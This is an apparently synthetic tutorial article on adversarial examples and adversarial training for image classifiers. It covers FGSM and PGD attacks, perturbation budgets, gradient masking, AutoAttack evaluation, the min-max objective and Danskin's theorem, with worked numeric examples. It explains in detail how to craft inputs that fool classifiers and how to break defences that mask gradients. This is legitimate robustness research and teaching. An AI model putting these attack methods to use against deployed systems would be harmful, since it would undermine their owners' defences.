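# Adversarial training: the min-max objective, the loss of clean accuracy, and the trained model as teacher of a purifier

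## Adversarial examples and how a defence is tested

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. It is mostly used on image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in the pixel values of a picture and return a score for each label on a fixed list. A good classifier labels nearly all ordinary photographs correctly, but someone who knows how it works can make it mislabel one of them by altering the photograph by an amount too small to see. Adversarial training trains the model on such altered pictures, with their correct labels. It is one of the few defences that have withstood determined attack, but the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures than a model with standard training, which uses only unaltered pictures.

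An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, give it a label they had chosen, "ostrich". AlexNet gave that label to every altered picture they printed, though a viewer could hardly tell the pictures from the originals. Lecturers at MIT and UMBC (the University of Maryland, Baltimore County) use a photograph of a pig to illustrate the same point. A classifier labels the original "pig" with 91% confidence, but after a faint pattern, multiplied by 0.005, is added, it labels the photograph "airliner" with 99% confidence.

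The pattern looks like random noise, but ordinary random noise does not have this effect. Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise to some images from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, until a person could hardly read them. The network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%.

### The budget

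Some limit on the change is necessary, since an attacker who swaps the pig for a photograph of an airliner has not fooled anybody. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition: x′ is a valid adversarial example for an input x if the model misclassifies x′ and the distance between the two is at most some small number ε. That number is the perturbation budget. Write δ = x′ − x for the perturbation, with one entry for every colour value of every pixel. Researchers mostly measure its size by one of two norms:

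‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value at once by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. This is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and for its hundred-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-sized photographs, the usual budget is 4/255.

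The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to change one colour value by half its range, or spread it evenly over all 3,072 values and change each by a little over 2/255 of its range. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so it makes sense that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) treats the ℓ2 setting as the weaker threat.

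Neither norm is a good model of a real attacker. Someone disguising a malicious program cares whether it still runs, not how many bytes have changed. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets are highly limited, but defend them because a model that fails under a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. Robustness within these budgets is necessary but not sufficient for robustness to real attacks. In *Position*, a critique of their own field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it a "toy" problem and judge it still largely unsolved.

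A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can compute anything the model's owner can. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, which may be full probabilities or just the predicted label, and the number of queries may also be capped. To get around the cap, the attacker can train a substitute model, construct adversarial examples against it, and submit them to the target.

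Such transfer attacks work because separately trained networks share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits against one small network and found that 20.3% of them also fooled a second, smaller network, while larger random noise never did. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) compared a large collection of defended classifiers and found that adversarial examples made against a standard model transfer strongly to both standard and robust models, whereas those made against a robust model transfer poorly to a standard one.

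Tests of a defence normally assume a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. A defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but must assume the attacker knows the method. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not vice versa.

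### One step along the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues found their perturbations by a slow numerical search. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the search with a single step. To explain why one step is enough, they started with a model far simpler than a neural network.

Suppose a linear model computes its score as w·x, the sum of the n input values, each multiplied by a weight. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the score increases most when each value moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so η = ε·sign(w). The increase is then ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, or εmn if m is their average magnitude. For the same ε and m, the score can therefore change more in a larger picture, which has more input values.

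For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the weights all have magnitude 0.02 and ε = 8/255, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by about 1.9. With random signs, most of the small shifts cancel and their total typically grows only with the square root of n, so the score moves by about 0.035, some 55 times less. This cancellation is why heavy static had so little effect on the digits.

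A neural network is not linear, but one can treat it as linear close to a given input. Training a network means lowering a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network with weights θ gives a poor answer for input x with correct label y. The gradient of J with respect to x lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

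x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The computation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. On MNIST, with a budget of ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. People can still read the altered digits without difficulty because the originals are almost pure black and white. On ImageNet, a budget of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

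Goodfellow and colleagues went further and argued that near-linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples, but there is evidence against this. A ReLU network, the common type, is made of linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) locates the boundaries between these pieces and reports that the path from an image to its FGSM counterpart crosses more of them than a path in a random direction does. The network is therefore less linear along the path where the argument requires it to be nearly linear. FGSM still works, and many small changes do add up to a large one in a linear model, but this explanation looks too simple as a full account of deep networks. FGSM is also a crude search because it takes only one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, returning to the permitted region after each, and finds adversarial examples that FGSM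 misses.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

A classifier is robust on a test image only if it gives the right label under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check them all, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the images on which it fails. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example. The measured figure is therefore at least as high as the true robust accuracy, and a weaker attack can overstate it more.

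A defence that looks robust under one attack can fail completely under another. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested a CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy was 89.48% under one gradient attack and 0% under another with the same budget. The two attacks used the same search method and differed mainly in the loss they tried to increase.

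A loss can mislead an attacker through nothing more than rounding. Classifiers turn their scores z into probabilities p, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where y is the correct label. Its gradient is

∇ₓ CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓ z_i

Suppose a classifier's scores are all multiplied by 1,000. Their order does not change, so the classifier makes exactly the same decisions and the same mistakes. But p_y is now so close to 1, and every other p_i so close to 0, that the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero, and an attacker who follows the gradient has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published model by reversing the process. They divided its scores by a constant, and an attack that had been nearly useless began to work. They also proposed a loss that ignores such scaling, the difference of logits ratio (logits being another name for the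 scores):

DLR = −(z_y − the largest other score) / (the highest score − the third highest)

Any common factor in the scores cancels.

This is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one major conference and found that seven relied on it. Some contained a step with no usable derivative. Others randomised the input or the network, so that each gradient the attacker computed was partly noise, and a few ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded. An attacker can get around a non-differentiable step by running it unchanged and substituting a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation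 (BPDA). Averaging the gradient over many draws is often enough to overcome randomness. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the other in part. Adversarial training was among the nine, showed no sign of masking, and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

They also listed five signs that masking is likely: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, a larger budget does not help the attacker, or an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero. Showing none of these signs does not prove that a defence is sound, although other researchers soon began to treat it as proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that some masked defences pass all five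 checks.

### Adaptive attacks

A defence has to survive an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of that defence, including any step that comes before the classifier. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have defeated more than 50 defences published at leading venues.

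In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. The inventors of nearly all these defences had already tested them with attacks they considered adaptive. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one.

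Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now needs qualifying, because language-model agents have broken some published defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (*AutoAdvExBench*, 2025) gave agents the papers and code of such defences and had them write the attacks. The best agent in the first version of the study succeeded against 21% of the real-world defences, and a combination of agents reached 37% in the later conference version, so most of the defences withstood the agents of 2025.

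### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every new defence is slow, and the results are hard to compare. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one to increase the cross-entropy loss and the other to increase the DLR loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes and uses no gradients. The defence fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

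Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test.

RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built on AutoAttack, ranks defended classifiers at the budgets given above. Bunzel counted 186 models on its four main lists in 2026, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as its standard tool. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimisation while processing an input, because no fixed set of attacks tests these reliably. These rules exclude many purifiers, networks that clean an input before a separate classifier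 receives it, because they add random noise.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for a defence within the rules. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input makes the network's output jump, and the gradient carries little information. Its inventors reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.5%, and most of the drop came from Square Attack, a black-box attack. When a black-box attack beats white-box ones, it is a symptom of gradient masking. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved.

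Published scores also depend on how faithfully people run the test. The experiments in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images, 40 steps instead of 100, and no FAB attack, and gave figures about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. This difference is harmless when every model in a comparison is tested the same way, but it matters more when two defences are only half a point apart. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers seldom test the attacks themselves rigorously, and offers a common protocol, AttackBench, for finding which implementations come closest to the true worst case.

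### Empirical and certified defences

The defences discussed so far are empirical, meaning that the only evidence for them is that known attacks fail. A certified defence has a mathematical proof that, for a given input, no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted label. The share of test inputs that have such a proof and are correctly classified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For one MNIST model that Croce and Hein examined, the lower bound was 93.32% and the upper bound, measured with AutoAttack, was 93.96%. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and on CIFAR-10 at the larger budgets, Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified defences could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training, which is an empirical defence.

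## The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss J small on average. If D is the distribution that inputs x and their labels y come from, the aim is

min over θ of E[ J(θ, x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

where E stands for the expected value. Nobody can compute this value exactly, so in practice the average runs over a training set, a procedure that statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. It usually produces a classifier that does well on new inputs from D. But an adversarial example is not a new input from D. Somebody has built it on purpose, and a low average over D sets no limit on the loss there.

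Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore changed the quantity that training minimises. In their version an adversary alters each input before the model receives it:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255. The label y stays the same, on the assumption that no perturbation in S is large enough to change what the picture shows. Standard training is the special case where S contains only δ = 0.

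Mądry and colleagues trace their min-max formula to Abraham Wald, a statistician who in 1945 published a theory of decisions that minimise the maximum risk. The theory later became the basis of robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics in which the planner knows only that certain quantities lie within an "uncertainty set" and looks for the decision that does best under the least favourable values. Two papers from 2015 had already applied versions of the idea to neural networks, but only with one-step attacks. One of them reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so the attack must have been weak.

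### Why the attacker moves last

In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss most for fixed weights θ. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses θ to keep that maximum loss low. Because the maximum is inside, the attacker chooses δ after seeing θ, and chooses a different δ for each input. This is the white-box attacker described in the previous section.

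Reversing the order would make the defender's task easier. Suppose the loss is (θ − δ)², where θ may be any number and δ must be −1 or +1. If the attacker commits first, the defender sets θ equal to δ and the loss is 0. If the defender commits first, the attacker picks whichever value is farther from θ, so the defender's best choice is θ = 0, which gives a loss of 1. In general, the attacker does at least as well moving last as moving first.

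In some problems, the order of the min and the max makes no difference. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, rely on the standard case, in which the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the perturbation. Such a problem has a saddle point, a choice of weights and perturbation where neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. They concede that deep networks do not meet these assumptions, so a defence against perturbations chosen in advance may not work against an attacker who responds to the finished model.

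### A linear model, where the maximum is exact

For a linear classifier with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, one can solve the inner problem with pencil and paper. The classifier computes w·x and predicts its sign. Its margin on an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right, and the logistic loss is

J = ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x)))

This loss falls as the margin grows, so the attacker only has to make the margin as small as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget the worst perturbation is the sign-aligned one from the previous section, now pointed against the correct label: δ = −yε·sign(w). It lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of w, is the sum of the weights' magnitudes. The inner maximum is therefore exactly

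ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁))

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives the formula in this form. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it in 2014, but their printed version also multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term by y, which is correct only for y = +1. Under an ℓ2 budget, the margin falls by ε‖w‖₂ instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives both results from the rule that an ℓp budget lowers the margin by ε times the ℓq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

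A model has weights w = (2, −1, 3), and an attacker with a budget of 0.1 perturbs the input x = (0.8, −0.4, 0.05), whose label is y = +1. Before the attack, the margin is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.15 = 2.15 and the loss is 0.110. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 6, so the attack lowers the margin by 0.6, to 1.55, and raises the loss to 0.192. The prediction is still right, and reversing it would take a budget of more than 2.15/6, or about 0.36.

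The table also shows how one step of gradient descent, with a step size of 1, would change each weight.

| | w₁ = 2 | w₂ = −1 | w₃ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input value | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| Contribution to the margin | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Input value after the attack | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.05 |
| Contribution after the attack | 1.4 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| Change in weight, standard training | +0.083 | −0.042 | +0.005 |
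| Change in weight, adversarial training | +0.123 | −0.053 | −0.009 |

Standard training increases the magnitude of all three weights, because all three input values support the correct label. Adversarial training increases the magnitude of w₁ and w₂ but shrinks w₃, because the attacker can shift the third input value, 0.05, by 0.1 and make it support the wrong label. In general, an example pulls a weight towards zero when the corresponding input value supports the correct label by less than ε. These pulls add up over the training set, and the examples with the smallest margins under attack contribute most.

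The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like ℓ1 regularisation, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small, but the attack's term sits inside the logarithm. An ℓ1 penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force λ however well the model is doing, whereas the pull from the attack is ε/(1 + exp(attacked margin)). This is 0.0175 in the example and would be 0.0007 at an attacked margin of 5. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that ℓ1 regularisation is more pessimistic, since its pull does not fade as the margin grows. They found the same in a deep network on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck with more than 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let it train but brought no benefit.

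Even this simple problem is not always easy to optimise. Feng and Paudice studied gradient descent on the formula above when some linear classifier classifies every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation. They proved that for any constant step size, the direction of w approaches the direction with the largest worst-case margin per unit length of w. But the distance between the two shrinks only in proportion to ln(ln t)/ln t after t steps, a ratio that is still about 0.19 after a million steps. Large steps can make the loss fall faster in standard training, but this is not guaranteed in adversarial training. For any budget ε and any number of steps, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss stays above its lowest possible value by an amount that depends only on ε.

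### Random noise and fixed sets of attacked examples

Training on randomly perturbed inputs would take less computation, but it would rarely expose the model to the worst case. Suppose each of the three input values above moves up or down by 0.1 at random. The average loss over the eight possible combinations is 0.117, hardly more than the 0.110 on the unaltered input. Only one combination produces the worst-case loss of 0.192. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the chance of hitting the worst combination would be one in 2³⁰⁷².

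Goodfellow and colleagues ran this comparison on MNIST with a budget of ε = 0.25. A network trained with a random +ε or −ε added to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. One trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%, about as many as a network with standard training. Training on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

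They made new adversarial examples throughout training, because a fixed set goes out of date as soon as the weights change. The three-weight model shows how badly a fixed set can fail. Suppose the third input value is 0.05y in every training image, and an attacker facing w₃ = 3 shifts it to −0.05y. The third value now perfectly predicts the opposite label, so retraining from scratch on these images makes w₃ negative. The attacker then returns to the original images and shifts the value the other way, to 0.15y, and retraining makes w₃ positive again. This procedure never reaches w₃ = 0, the stable solution of the min-max objective.

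Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that, for a linear classifier with robust and non-robust features, alternating between the best attack and the classifier's best response may never converge, although the game's unique equilibrium gives a robust classifier. Practical adversarial training changes the weights only slightly before each new attack, which makes large swings less likely but does not rule out cycles. *AT-Field*, presented in January 2026, argues that even the training loss may fail to converge because of how examples in different batches interact.

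### Projected gradient descent

There is no formula for the inner maximum of a neural network, so the defender has to search for it. FGSM finds the maximum exactly for the linear model above, but it can be a poor approximation on a deep network. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1% of such examples correctly, but none of those found by a seven-step search.

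That search was projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point x⁰ within the budget around x and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker clips each value to within ε of the original, and then to the valid pixel range. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. The method is called projected gradient descent because it descends on the negative of the loss, which means it climbs the loss itself.

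This example shows one step of the attack on three colour values, in units of 1/255. The original values are 100, 200 and 3, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The random start adds 7, −3 and −2, giving 107, 197 and 1, where the gradient is (0.3, −0.02, −1.1). The step uses only the gradient's signs, so it moves each value by 2, to 109, 195 and −1. The value 109 is 9 above its original, so the projection lowers it to 108. The value 195 is within its budget and stays the same. The value −1 is also within its budget, but colour values cannot be negative, so it becomes 0. The next step computes a new gradient at 108, 195 and 0, whereas FGSM computes only one gradient.

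The random start matters because the gradient at the original image can be unrepresentative of the gradients nearby. An evaluator may run the attack from many starting points and keep the worst result. Mądry and colleagues saw no need for this in training, since each image is used many times, with a new starting point each time. For CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, the values in the example.

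### Danskin's theorem

The defender needs to know how the worst-case loss φ(θ) = max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) changes with the weights θ, but the worst perturbation δ also changes with them. Despite this, adversarial training finds a perturbation, holds it fixed, and takes an ordinary training step on the altered input. The usual justification for holding it fixed is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s.

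Its conditions are that S is compact (closed and bounded, as the budget's box is), that J is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that this gradient varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then the rate at which φ changes as the weights move in a direction h is

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇θ J(θ, x + δ*, y)

where δ* runs over all the perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, the gradient of φ is simply the gradient of J with δ* held fixed. A small change in the weights does move the worst perturbation a little, but δ* is already at the top, so to a first approximation that movement adds nothing to the loss. In the linear model one can check this directly. Differentiating ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁)) gives the same weight changes as the last row of the table, where the perturbation was fixed.

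These conditions don't fully hold in practice. Most networks contain ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, so J is not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks take up no volume and that training will almost never land on one. This seems reasonable, but PGD's failure to find true maxima is harder to dismiss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is only approximate. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) discusses a more general version that allows kinks but still requires an optimal perturbation. If the perturbation is not optimal, the computed gradient can be zero even though the loss could still fall, and training stops.

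Mądry and colleagues extend the argument to approximate maximisers. A local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region, and the step makes the model more robust to that attacker. The argument is sound for that attacker, but the loss may still rise elsewhere within the budget.

They also state in a corollary that the negative gradient at any maximiser, if it is not zero, is a direction in which φ falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this can fail when several maximisers tie. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a counterexample. Let J = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of 0, so every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ =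 1, the gradient is 1 and the corollary implies that lowering θ reduces φ, but |θ| rises whether θ is lowered or raised from 0.

The original proof shows that φ rises along the gradient and concludes that it must fall in the opposite direction. This inference is valid where φ is smooth, but not at a kink. In Cevher's example the problem arises at a minimum, but it can also arise elsewhere. For example, if J = 2θ₁δ + θ₂, then φ = 2|θ₁| + θ₂. A point with θ₁ = 0 is not a minimum, because lowering θ₂ alone would reduce φ. Yet with δ = 1 the gradient of J is (2, 1), and a step of size t against it increases φ by 4t − t = 3t, however small t is.

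When J is convex in the weights, as in the logistic example, ties cause fewer problems. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the convex form of the theorem, in which the gradient at any maximiser is a valid subgradient. A subgradient is a generalised slope that suitable methods can follow to the minimum, even though single steps may increase the objective. This form does not apply to deep networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights.

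Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, which *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes as finding the best weighted combination of the gradients from several adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, they found that it raised robustness faster than PGD early in training. But PGD did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, the type used in practice, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. Danskin's theorem therefore gives a reason to expect adversarial training to work but does not prove that it does. The stronger evidence is that the adversarial loss fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained their networks.

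### Is PGD a universal first-order adversary?

An attack that stops at a poor local maximum would train the model against the wrong perturbations. To find out how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, for both standard and adversarially trained networks, and were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

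The runs ended at different perturbations, which were about as far apart as random points in the box and at angles close to 90 degrees to each other. Along the line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. There seem to be a great many maxima with nearly the same loss.

From this they conjectured that PGD is "universal" among first-order attacks, meaning attacks that use only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If no such attack finds a much higher loss than PGD does, a network robust to PGD is robust to all first-order attacks. They compared the idea to modern cryptography, which protects against adversaries with limited computing power. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima of the loss might exist.

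If none of the 100,000 restarts reached a higher maximum, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 random starting points lead to one. This is strong evidence about PGD with uniform starts and the cross-entropy loss, but an attacker can choose starting points differently or maximize a different loss.

Changing the loss can strengthen a PGD attack. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) targeted one wrong label at a time, trying to raise its score above the correct label's. This reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.03%, compared with 45.8% under the strongest attack in the original paper. On their MNIST model, a better-tuned ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 89.3% in the original paper. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*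 (2022) reports a similar gain from switching between losses during a run. On one CIFAR-10 model, the best single loss left 46.62% accuracy and a combination of three left 44.50%.

Gowal and colleagues also showed that PGD can fail on a linear model with more than two classes. For example, if an input has a single value, lowering it far enough might make the model predict one wrong label, while raising it brings another wrong label's score close to the correct label's but never above it. An attack that starts on the upper side moves to the upper end of the allowed range and stops there, with the prediction still correct. In a million trials with random three-class linear models, PGD with two restarts found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, while targeting each wrong label in turn found one in all of them.

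Restarts can matter more than the tight clusters of loss values suggest, because a small difference in loss is enough to change the predicted label of an image near the boundary. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that 100 steps of PGD without restarts left a CIFAR-10 model with 57.2% accuracy, while an outside evaluator who used 1,000 restarts reduced it to 52.9%. The second figure comes from only 1,000 test images, so sampling error could account for a point or two of the gap, but probably not all of it.

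These are differences of one to four points, and the conjecture has held up fairly well for networks with ordinary adversarial training. It does not hold for defences in general, since gradient masking can prevent PGD from finding adversarial examples. Restarts do not always help. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) tested several defences with 400 steps of PGD and 100 restarts, which still greatly overstated their robustness compared with a different gradient attack. The shape of the loss curve is not a reliable check on robustness either. In a small study on images of clothing, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) found that the average loss rose in much the same way during PGD on adversarially trained models with substantially different robust accuracies.

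An exact alternative exists for small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports a solver that, for one MNIST classifier at a perturbation budget of 0.1, found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. Across the networks in that study, the solver found more adversarial examples than a strong first-order attack did.

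### What a low value guarantees

If the highest cross-entropy loss an attacker can reach on an input is below ln 2, about 0.693, the correct label has a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so the model always classifies that input correctly. Let ρ be the average of this worst-case loss over all inputs. Since the loss is never negative, it can reach ln 2 on at most a fraction ρ/ln 2 of them. If ρ were 0.07, for example, robust accuracy would be at least 89.9%, whatever method the attacker used.

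But this bound holds only if ρ is computed with the true maximum and over the true distribution. As Gowal and colleagues note, a value of ρ measured with PGD is only a lower bound on the true value, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. A measured 0.07 therefore doesn't prove that the true value is that low. The average over the training set can also be far lower than the average over new inputs. And because ρ is an average, it can be low even if the model fails completely on a few inputs.

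The guarantee also covers only perturbations in S, the set allowed during training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply on slightly larger perturbations. Rotating an image or putting a sticker on a road sign usually makes a change that lies outside such a set.

A high value, however, does not prove that a classifier is fragile, because the loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. A classifier that gave all ten CIFAR-10 labels nearly equal probabilities, with the correct label always slightly ahead, would be perfectly robust and still have a loss of about ln 10, or 2.3.

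Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) raise a related objection in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. The attacker aims to cause a wrong label, and maximising cross-entropy does not always achieve this. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and two wrong labels 0.30 each, while a second gives the correct label 0.48 and one wrong label 0.51. The first has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.73), but only the second causes a mistake. They propose that the attacker instead maximise the lead of the highest-scoring wrong label over the correct one, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. Because the two sides then optimise different quantities, the problem is no longer a min-max problem in the strict sense.

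The formula does not guarantee that a low value is achievable. A boundary that separates whole boxes of inputs may need to be far more complicated than one that separates single points, and a small network may be unable to represent it. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks learned to give every image the same label, although they could learn to classify accurately with standard training.

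## The training procedure and the robustness it has reached

In practice, adversarial training is a loop that alternates between attacking a batch of images and updating the weights. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of training images, for instance 1,024 of them, with their labels. Crop and flip them at random, as in standard training.
2. Run K steps of PGD on each image from a random starting point within the budget, with a step size of 2/255. The weights stay fixed throughout.
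3. Compute the loss on the final perturbed images, with the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights. Update the weights to lower this loss.
4. Discard the perturbed images and start again with a new batch.

Mądry and colleagues used K = 7 on CIFAR-10, and K = 10 later became common. With a step size of 2/255, seven steps can move a value by 14/255, slightly less than the full width of the allowed range (16/255), and ten steps can move it by 20/255.

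### What an update costs

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. An adversarial update with K attack steps therefore needs K + 1 passes of each kind, where a standard update needs one. With K = 10, one epoch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes as many passes as 11 epochs of standard training.

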